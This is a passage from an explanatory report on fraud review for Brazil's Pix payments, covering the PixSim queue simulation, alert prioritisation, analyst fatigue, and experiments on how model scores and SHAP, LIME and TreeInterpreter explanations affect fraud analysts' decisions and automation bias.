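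Victims rarely get settled money back. In 2025 the central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims, usually because the receiving account was already empty or nearly empty. *PixSim* describes a case from the central bank's training material in which criminals took money from five victims. The money left the first accounts within two to four minutes, and R$863,000 moved through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

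A staffing shortage on Pix therefore leads to missed fraud. In the simulation described below, about 6% of one policy's alerts were payments by fraud victims, so if 100 typical alerts expire, about six victims lose their money unless someone recovers it later. If the bank refused expired payments by default, it would stop those six but also refuse every legitimate one among the 100. British banks have days rather than minutes to review a payment, so they can leave an overnight backlog for the morning shift.

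Banks also differ in which payments they hold. In slides, Banco Central do Brasil (2025) distinguishes "founded suspicion" of fraud, where the bank must reject the payment, from mere "suspicion", where it may use the extra time. It lists the lack of objective criteria for either as a problem. In August 2026 the central bank said these differences let some high-value payments outside business hours go through without careful review, according to *Banco Central estuda interligar Pix com sistemas de outros países* (2026), a news report. The central bank plans to set minimum criteria and to calculate its own fraud probability for every Pix payment in real time.

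Correio do Brasil's *BC poderá reter pagamentos feitos por PIX, na madrugada* (2026) reported that the central bank was also studying holds of up to 72 hours for high-value payments made overnight, when banks usually have smaller security teams. The bank had not yet decided which amounts and hours the holds would cover. Longer holds would give the day shift time to review these payments, but would also make honest customers wait longer.

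### How PixSim models the queue

*PixSim*, published in September 2026, simulates the whole process, from the payment and the fraud score to the analysts' queue and the attempt to recover stolen money. Each standard run covers 30 days, with 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million payments. The fraud model is trained on data from the first 10 days, and the bank's policy is tested over the other 20.

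Much of the simulated traffic follows central-bank data, including the daily pattern of payments, their average value and the rate of accepted fraud claims, which is about one payment in 18,000. The researchers tuned four further parameters, which mostly concern money mules and the banks that receive stolen money, to match published figures for 2025. The full simulation then recovered 9.6% of contested value, against 9.0% in reality. It was less accurate for February to April 2026, when the real rate was 14.2% and the simulated rate was 11.4%. The rules and the mix of cases both changed in those months.

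The analysts' behaviour, by contrast, is assumed. They work through alerts in order of arrival and take a median of six minutes on each, a figure for which the researchers had no public source. They stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of scams in which the customer makes the payment, because a takeover leaves signs such as an unfamiliar device. They wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. Their accuracy does not change with the length of the queue or the shift.

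The researchers compared four policies:

- **Pass all** lets every payment through.
- **Budget threshold** sends payments above a fixed score to analysts, up to an hourly limit.
- **Threshold and block** also sends payments above a fixed score to analysts, but refuses the very highest scores automatically.
- **Queue-aware** raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows, so that analysts receive fewer alerts when they are busy.

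### What the team size and the shifts changed

The table shows average results. "Lost" is the share of victims' money that nobody stopped or recovered, and "stopped at once" is the share that the policy or an analyst stopped before it left the victim's bank.

| | Six analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | Six analysts, flat shifts | Three analysts, shifts matched to arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: pass all | 78.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
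| Lost: budget threshold | 40.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Lost: threshold and block | 12.1% | 27.1% | 32.0% |
| Lost: queue-aware | 22.1% | 26.7% | 31.4% |
| Alerts expired: threshold and block | 2% | 52% | 77% |
| Alerts expired: queue-aware | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Stopped at once: threshold and block | 56.5% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Stopped at once: queue-aware | 51.6% | 44.7% | 40.2% |

Under threshold and block, matching analysts' shifts to alert arrivals cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2% and more than halved the losses, with the same number of analyst hours and the same fraud model.

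With a full team and matched shifts, threshold and block lost 10 percentage points less than the queue-aware policy, because it refused the most suspicious payments without using analysts' time. It also refused about 400 legitimate payments in 20 days, compared with about 300 under the queue-aware policy. Analysts made roughly 360 of those 400 wrongful refusals, and the automatic rule made the rest.

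Halving the team removed this advantage. The threshold-and-block policy kept sending alerts at the same rate, and 77% of them expired. The queue-aware policy sent fewer alerts, of which 12% expired. The two policies' total losses were too close to tell apart.

The researchers next tried teams of four and five analysts to find where the advantage disappeared. In the first ten simulated months, threshold and block still did better with five analysts, but the queue-aware policy lost 4.6 points less with four. The researchers then chose a test for this reversal before running ten new months. In those months, the gap with four analysts shrank to 1.7 points (95% interval −1.6 to 5.1), so the new runs did not confirm that the queue-aware policy is better for a team of that size.

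Expiry also rose more than the shortage of staff would suggest. *PixSim* set the volume of alerts to occupy about five analysts, so four should have had time for about 80% of them. Yet with four analysts, 59% of alerts expired under threshold and block, up from 19% with five. This is probably because, as in the example above, analysts who take the oldest alert first spend their time on payments that settle before they finish. *PixSim* does not test any other order, so it is unknown how much a different one would help.

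Shorter reviews add capacity, as extra staff would. If four analysts cut their average review time by a third, they could handle as many alerts as six did before. This is the main attraction of software agents that prepare cases for analysts. But even if a vendor claims that its product saves a certain number of minutes per alert, that does not show that fewer frauds get through. The bank also needs to know how many alerts still expire and whether the faster decisions are as accurate.

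### How far the simulated results carry over

The loss figures assume that every bank in the country adopts the same policy. If a payment gets past the victim's bank, another bank may stop the criminals from moving the money on. Under threshold and block with a full team, these later stops held 23% of victims' money. A bank that adopts a policy alone can't count on other banks to make these stops, so the share stopped at once is a better guide to what it would achieve.

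By that measure, threshold and block leads by only 5 points with a full team and trails by 16 with half a team. A single bank that is short of analysts therefore has a stronger reason to use a queue-aware policy than the total losses suggest.

The results also depend on how good the fraud scores are. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the scores and measured their quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen victim's payment scores higher than a randomly chosen payment of another kind. The original scores had an AUC of about 0.94 in these runs. At an AUC of 0.82, threshold and block lost 57% of victims' money. At 0.70, it refused about 423,000 legitimate payments, and the total cost was nearly eight times the money victims had at stake.

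The queue-aware policy failed at a smaller loss of score quality. Its threshold could not rise above 0.999, and at an AUC of 0.87 so many payments scored above that limit that 99% of alerts expired. A variant that sends analysts only the highest-scoring share of payments, and shrinks that share as the queue grows, still worked at this AUC but did worse than the original when the scores were good.

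A surge in fraud has much the same effect as a shortage of staff. When the researchers multiplied the fraud rate by five without changing the team or policies, every policy that used analysts immediately stopped only 9% to 16% of victims' money.

### Which alert to review next

When analysts can't review everything, the order of the queue decides which customers get a review. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) makes this point about money-laundering teams, whose capacity is fixed. A bank could order alerts by risk score or by the value of the payment, but neither accounts for how long a review takes or how likely it is to succeed. An alternative is to order them by the expected loss that a review avoids per minute:

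p × s × v ÷ t

Here p is the probability of fraud, s is the chance that an analyst stops the payment if it is fraudulent, v is its value and t is the review time in minutes. In this invented example, one analyst has 12 minutes before four payments settle:

| Payment | Value | Probability of fraud | Chance of stopping a fraud | Review time | Expected loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
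| A | R$20,000 | 5% | 50% | 12 min | R$500 | R$42 |
| B | R$3,000 | 40% | 80% | 6 min | R$960 | R$160 |
| C | R$6,000 | 20% | 50% | 6 min | R$600 | R$100 |
| D | R$200 | 60% | 50% | 6 min | R$60 | R$10 |

If the analyst starts with the largest payment, A takes all 12 minutes and the expected saving is R$500. Starting with the highest risk score means reviewing D and B, for an expected saving of R$1,020. Ordering by loss avoided per minute means reviewing B and C, for an expected saving of R$1,560.

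Payment D is not reviewed, although it is the most likely of the four to be fraudulent. On a busy day the same would happen to nearly every small payment, and R$200 may matter more to the person who loses it than R$6,000 does to a company. Criminals who noticed this could also split their thefts into small amounts. A bank can reserve some of the analysts' time for small payments, or weight each loss by what the customer can afford. It can also refuse small payments automatically when the risk is very high, though this will block some legitimate ones.

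The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing honest customers and the time left on each alert. If B had 50 minutes left and C had seven, the analyst should start with C, because B can wait.

Any such ordering depends on the quality of the estimates behind it. *CT0* (2026) used a model to rank about 47,000 groups of cybersecurity alerts and assumed that a team had time for a quarter of them. The model's ranking put only 6.0% of the groups linked to real attack events within that quarter, compared with 42.4% for ranking by a simple count and about 25% expected from choosing at random. The result shows that a model's ranking can be worse than choosing at random, but not that model rankings are bad in general, because this model had very little information about each group.

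Other ranking methods have had only limited tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of cybersecurity research, covers a 2019 method that chooses alerts within a limit on analysts' capacity and a 2022 method that learns from analysts' feedback, both tested only in simulation. In money laundering, a ranking is hard to check even afterwards. In the dataset used for *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, about 66% of the account holders in the test period have no label showing whether they were involved in crime.

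### Fatigue

Real analysts, unlike the simulated ones in *PixSim*, may become less accurate as they work through a long queue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a form of learning to defer that allows for this. It assumes that a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with the number of cases they have decided, n:

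accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

The midpoint m is the number of cases at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. With a peak of 90%, a floor of 60%, a midpoint of 50 cases and a k of 0.1, accuracy is about 89% after 20 cases, 75% after 50 and 61% after 80.

FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions whether to give each case to the model or to the person. Its choice depends on the case and on how many cases the person has already decided, because each case it assigns to the person makes them less accurate on later ones. Early in a session, the person may therefore get a hard case that FALCON would give to the model later. FALCON must also keep the person's share of the work within set limits.

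Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, microscope images of collagen fibres, and photographs labelled by emotion. Its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between person and model, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the everyday objects, the advantage was about 5 points when the simulated people tired quickly and the methods had trained on that pattern. It was less than 1 point when the simulated people hardly tired.

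All the people in these tests were simulated, although one test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls (calling a patient back for further tests) fell from 78% to 66% over the course of 100 consecutive mammograms. FALCON again did better than the other methods when a simulated person classifying colon tissue tired at this rate. If fraud analysts' detection rate followed the same curve, they would miss about 50% more frauds at the end of a session than at the start. But reading mammograms is a different task, and none of the tests used fraud data. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover until the next session, so it can't help a manager decide when to schedule breaks.

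A bank could measure how quickly its analysts tire by inserting past cases with known outcomes at random points in each shift and comparing accuracy on those cases at different hours. Comparing error rates on ordinary alerts could be misleading, because the alerts that arrive late at night may be harder.

Even with good measurements, a bank would have to decide what to do with the alerts it withholds from tired analysts. FALCON has the model decide them, but in a review band the model is least certain about those cases. If the bank leaves them in the queue instead, the flagged Pix payments settle when the hold window closes.

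## What scores and explanations do to analysts' decisions

The information shown with an alert can change how long analysts take to decide and what they decide. Besides the payment details, the screen may show the model's risk score and a feature attribution, an explanation that lists the inputs that raised or lowered the score and their weights. Developers hope that the score saves time and that the explanation helps the analyst notice when the score is wrong.

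### How LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter explain a score

The online merchant's random forest combines too many decision trees for anyone to see directly why it gave a case its score. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter are popular methods for explaining a score after the model has produced it. A small invented model shows how they differ. It scores an order 100 if both the delivery address and the device are new, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of new or known address and new or known device are equally common, so the average score is 25. When an order scores 100, the explanation has to account for the 75 points above the average.

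TreeInterpreter follows the order's path through each tree and records how the average score changes at every step. Suppose the tree checks the address first. A new address raises the average score from 25 to 50, so the address gets 25 points. The device check then raises the score from 50 to 100, so the device gets 50. The two features matter equally in this model, but the one the tree checks later gets twice the credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that this bias is general, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) attributes the method's inconsistency to its using only one ordering of the features.

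SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages over every order in which the features could be added. The address adds 25 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so it gets 37.5, and so does the device. With d features, the weight of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other features, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S keep their actual values. The weights and the average score always add up to the order's score. A model with 111 features has too many sets to go through, so researchers use a faster method, TreeSHAP, for tree-based models.

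LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works with any model. It makes many altered copies of the order, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. If all four combinations in the example counted equally, the sum would start at −25 and add 50 for each feature. It would give our order 75 instead of the model's 100, because a weighted sum can only approximate the model. LIME alters the copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations.

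An attribution describes the model, so it can be accurate even when the score is wrong. If the model's data doesn't show that an address belongs to a parcel-forwarding depot, the explanation won't mention the depot either. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes two ways an explanation could still help an analyst catch an error. A reason that makes no sense casts doubt on the score, and an unexpected reason can draw attention to a detail the analyst would have overlooked.

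### The first experiment at the merchant

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested the three methods with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed past orders from the merchant's review band. The analysts first saw only the data on each order, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest weights, in plain language, with features that pushed the score towards fraud in red and those that pushed it away in green.

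The features listed in an explanation depended heavily on the method. For the same order, SHAP and TreeInterpreter listed six features each, but only about half were the same. LIME used 34 of the 111 features across all the orders, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, so analysts kept seeing much the same list.

The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline them.

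| Screen | Orders | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

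The score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but less accurate. Their accuracy was 51%, barely better than if they had approved every order. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about 8% of the time, which counts as statistically significant only because the study used a lenient threshold of 10%.

Jesus and colleagues report that accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with an explanation than with the score alone, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly change decision time either. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, later described the study as having found a statistically significant gain from explanations.

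### The second experiment, with placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more like their normal work. This time, 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the actual review band, and analysts could escalate them. Each condition had 500 orders. The researchers also measured percent dollar regret, the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions.

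The researchers added two placebo explanations, because a list of reasons might change how carefully people work regardless of its content. One showed randomly chosen features. The other showed irrelevant facts, randomly colored red or green, such as the seconds on the order's time stamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

| Screen | Regret | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Escalated |
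|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
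| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score again saved time, which is the most consistent result of the two experiments, but this time most of the saving came from fewer escalations. The times in the second experiment include a ten-minute penalty for every escalation, which adds about 35 seconds to the average with data only (5.9% of 600 seconds) and 13 seconds with the score. Fewer escalations therefore account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and quicker reviews for only about 6.

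This time, the score raised accuracy by almost six points. Analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught no more frauds. Because the merchant loses much more from a missed fraud than from a declined legitimate order, regret fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Even with the score, analysts missed about half of the frauds.

Explanations did not improve any of these results compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP increased the average time by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both significantly. Without the escalation penalty, analysts spent about 38 seconds on an order with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a placebo. Reading a list of reasons seems to take several seconds whether the explanation is real or a placebo.

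Yet analysts felt more confident when they had a score or explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence after each decision. The analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with real explanations. Confidence was highest with LIME, which also had the highest regret.

The placebos did not raise confidence in this way. Analysts also rated the information on the placebo screens worse than that on the data-only screen, although the placebo screens included all the same data. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but their decisions were about as good with either. A firm that chooses an explanation tool by how helpful analysts find it could easily pick one that doesn't improve their decisions.

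### Fewer frauds caught with explanations

Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds in all five conditions with an explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone. For the real explanations, the drop from 49% to about 39% was not statistically significant. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to seven or eight cases per condition.

The largest fall, to 30%, came with the irrelevant facts. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about 1.5% of the time. One such result is less surprising when there are five conditions to compare.

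If the fall is real, the explanations may not have caused it. Analysts declined 22% of orders in the first stage, 17% in the second and 12% to 16% in the third. They may have become more willing to approve orders as the experiment went on, which would reduce both wrongful declines and frauds caught. The placebos came last, so this would be clearest in their results. The conditions always ran in the same order, so the data can't separate the effect of explanations from that of practice.

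### Why the experiments disagree about the score

When analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points in the first experiment and rose by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the experiments' designs, above all to the share of fraud. An analyst who approves more orders tends to become more accurate when 15% of orders are fraudulent, but not when 50% are.

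The difference in the share of fraud in each set does not explain why the experiments disagree. At the first experiment's error rates, accuracy on a set with 15% fraud would still have fallen when analysts saw the score, from about 77% to 72%. At the second experiment's error rates, accuracy on a set with 50% fraud would still have risen, from about 65% to 69%. Either the analysts used the score differently in the two experiments, or chance affected the results.

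One likely reason analysts used the score differently is that the artificial sample made it misleading. Raising the share of fraud from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud at any score by almost six. A score that normally meant a 10% risk would have meant about 39% in the first experiment. Analysts who relied on their experience of the score would have approved too many frauds, and the share of fraud that analysts caught did fall from 36% to 25%.

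But this would not explain why they also declined more legitimate orders. Chance probably contributed too, because each of those two conditions had only about 100 frauds and 100 legitimate orders. The second experiment is the better guide to normal work because it was larger and its orders had the usual mix.

### What three analysts can and can't show

The study included all three of the merchant's analysts, but three are too few to show how a tool would affect fraud analysts in general. The researchers assigned orders to conditions at random and adjusted for differences in the analysts' speed and accuracy, which supports the comparison of screens at this merchant. Another team might read explanations more quickly or trust them less.

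The estimates of regret are also imprecise. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recalculated them with 90% intervals: 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. An explanation could have raised or lowered regret by one or two percentage points without the experiment detecting it.

The study's figures also suggest that LIME's poor result may be partly due to the orders analysts reviewed with it. Each condition used different orders, and the fraud model's decisions alone had a regret of 16.4% on LIME's orders, compared with 10.2% to 13.3% on the others. Analysts had lower regret than the model alone in all four of these conditions, although the intervals overlap. With the score and no explanation, for instance, the analysts' regret was 9.2% and the model's was 13.3%.

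The second experiment assumes that senior analysts always decide correctly, which favours the screens that led to more escalations, especially the one with data only. If senior analysts made some mistakes, the score would look slightly better by comparison.

Analysts also worked under less pressure than usual and got no feedback on their mistakes. One analyst ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Another checked the explanations against the data but expected to get faster after learning to trust them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some of this checking would not happen in normal work. If so, the experiment exaggerates the slowdown. Analysts might also learn to get more from explanations with months of practice and feedback, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

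### Replacing the analysts with a model

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin and colleagues tried a cheaper way to screen explanation methods. They trained another model on 1,000 orders to do the analyst's task of predicting which orders were fraudulent, given an order's 112 details, the fraud score and an explanation. They then calculated the model's regret on 500 orders that the real analysts had reviewed. If an explanation contains useful information about fraud, this simulated analyst should do better with it.

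Its regret was 9.7% without explanations, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The intervals overlapped too much to distinguish any method from no explanation. The researchers consider the match with the real analysts' results initial evidence for testing explanations this way first. The evidence is weak, since two experiments can easily both find no difference when both are too small to detect one.

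The test also leaves out the main ways an explanation might help a person. The model can in principle calculate everything in an attribution from the order, so a program that processes all 112 details may gain little from the attribution. A person in a hurry might gain more from having the right detail pointed out. For individual orders, the simulated analyst predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

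In a second test, the simulated analyst received only the score and the six features in the explanation. Its regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%. It rose to 9.7% with TreeSHAP, which was within the margin of error, and to 15.2% with LIME. Most of the useful information in an order may therefore fit into a short list of features, if the method selects them well. It is unclear whether analysts could work from such a list, because they told the researchers that when an order is legitimate, all its details are about equally important.

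### Later trials and the wider evidence

A larger trial supports a similar conclusion about explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Four of the five datasets were public and covered subjects such as credit and maternal health, and the fifth contained real card payments. Participants always saw the model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP. The versions differ in what they substitute for the value of an omitted feature, such as zero, the average, or values from similar cases.

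None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy, but three raised the odds of a participant reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. The trial does not rule out a moderate effect on accuracy. For the version that raised confidence most, the results are compatible with odds of a correct decision anywhere from about a third lower to over 40% higher.

The researchers call higher confidence with unchanged accuracy a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite conflicting evidence. This claim goes beyond their results, because people can feel surer of a decision without following the model more often, and the trial did not report how often participants followed it.

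The trial also tested the automatic measures that developers use to compare explanations. Some check whether the model becomes less certain when the features an explanation ranks highest are removed. The measures did not predict which explanations participants found clear. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although developers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

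In other fields, explanations appear to help a little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Explanations raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In the studies with the soundest methods, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. A simple two-group comparison would need about 1,900 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably, so the fraud experiments were too small to do so.

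Much of the favourable evidence from financial crime teams is opinion. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced the path of the money over lists of features. The three analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* said that written summaries of money-mule alerts reduced their mental effort. Neither study reports whether the explanations led to more correct decisions. Such ratings are poor evidence of better decisions, since confidence rose at the merchant but decisions did not improve. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives system designers the same warning about written rationales, and acknowledges that it did not test its own with fraud analysts.

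### Catching the model's errors

These averages don't show whether explanations help analysts catch the model's mistakes. Suppose the score is right in 80 of 100 cases and misleading in the other 20. Without an explanation, analysts decide 70 of the 80 correctly and 10 of the 20. With an explanation, they decide 76 of the 80 correctly but only 4 of the 20. Their accuracy is 80% both times, but the number of model errors they catch falls from 10 to 4.

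Neither experiment at the merchant separated the two groups of cases in this way. Separating them is harder in a review band than in the example, because the model gives a score there without recommending a decision. The researchers would first have to decide which scores count as misleading, such as a score near the bottom of the band for a case that was fraud.

Weerts and colleagues ran a more direct test, though not with fraud analysts. They showed 102 undergraduates cases that a model had flagged and asked whether each flag was right. The model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged 59% of cases correctly when they saw the model's confidence score, and 61% after they also saw a SHAP explanation. The test was large enough to rule out a difference of five points or more. They also found no significant difference in a second test, in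 which 57 people, mainly graduate students, judged predictions of school mathematics grades.

The explanations changed how people reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw an explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see one. But drawing attention to this detail evidently didn't make the judgement more accurate. In their written accounts of the first test, students also relied heavily on the model's confidence score, which is poor evidence for spotting the model's mistakes. Experienced fraud analysts might make better use of an unexpected detail. The model had flagged every case, so the tests cover false alarms but not missed fraud.

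In the trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth. Explanations had a much smaller effect. Participants may have followed the misleading scores, or the cases hard for the model may have been hard for people too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the merchant's model picks up the same signals as the merchant's analysts. If so, listing those signals will seldom give analysts new information about the orders the model gets wrong.

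The reviews from the 2026 trial are public, so other researchers could check whether explanations helped or harmed decisions when the score was misleading. But they would need more data on professional fraud analysts to answer even the simpler question of whether explanations reduce the share of frauds these analysts catch. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% reliably would take about 390 frauds per condition. At the merchant's base rate, that means about 2,600 orders, five times as many as the second experiment used and roughly a working week for one analyst.

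## Designing the review screen to reduce overreliance

The merchant's analysts became more confident in their decisions when they saw explanations, but their decisions did not improve. Designers have tried other changes to the screen, many meant to reduce automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. A fraud analyst might decline an order because of its high score, even though the customer has sent presents to the same address every December. In an error of omission, which is the more expensive kind for an online merchant, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst might approve a low-scoring order without noticing that the billing email changed an hour earlier.

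People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A screen that makes analysts rely less on the score can therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Whether it prevents more than it causes depends on how often the analyst is right when the analyst and the system disagree.

### How strongly experts follow wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the staff had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires.

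In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), a participant who had answered correctly without AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. On average, estimates still moved closer to the truth, from about 14 percentage points away to 12. As with accuracy and regret in fraud review, a tool can improve estimates on average and still push some across the decision threshold to the wrong side.

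The 7% is a rough figure. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency. How many is unknown, because no group judged the images twice without AI.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Participants switched to wrong answers equally often with and without it, but with the countdown those answers were further from the truth (off by 28 points on average, against 19). Participants also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general when under time pressure. The researchers point out that a countdown is not the same as a long queue, but the result is a reason to worry about analysts who must decide before a hold window closes.

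Another medical experiment found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, whereas the pathologists' AI was badly wrong on many of the images. Experts may follow wrong advice mostly when they have come to trust the system. If so, fraud analysts would find a model's mistakes hardest to catch when the model is usually right.

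Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than the paid crowd workers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Most of the nine used crowd workers or gave experts a task outside their jobs. Among the studies of experts on realistic tasks, three found much weaker evidence and four found none. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the machine's advice.

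The studies in the survey also differ in their tasks and systems, so a comparison on the same task is more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made teaching decisions with an AI label that was sometimes wrong. When the label was wrong, crowd workers made the wrong decision 76% of the time. Expertise helped, but tutors were still wrong 66% of the time. Both rates include mistakes that people would have made without the label. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups. Students also became 3.4 points less accurate on examinations that showed disease, the equivalent of fraudulent cases.

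### What happened when a fault corrupted the scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides rare evidence from people at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. Because some database queries wrongly returned zeros, the score they saw was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers later calculated what it should have been.

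When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases to investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others. When a case deserved the highest-risk label, workers were about equally likely to send it to investigation whatever score they saw, so low scores evidently caused few errors of omission.

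Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent clearly fewer of these cases to investigation only at the top of the scale. Closing a case with the highest-risk label without an investigation required a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of all cases with that label to investigation, and they still sent 57% of those where the fault had produced the label.

The call workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. Someone who always weighed both the score and the family's history would also have investigated more of the cases scored too low, because those families had worse histories. Either way, the workers needed information other than the score. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A fraud analyst whose screen takes its data from the same faulty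 query as the model lacks that independent information, and a new analyst may never have judged an order without a score.

### Deciding before the score appears

In this design, the analyst first sees only the order and records a provisional decision. The software then shows the score, and the analyst may change the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants also record their main evidence and their confidence from 0 to 100%.

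The order is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their final judgement towards it. Researchers class this ordering as a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. In the laboratory study *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 participants.

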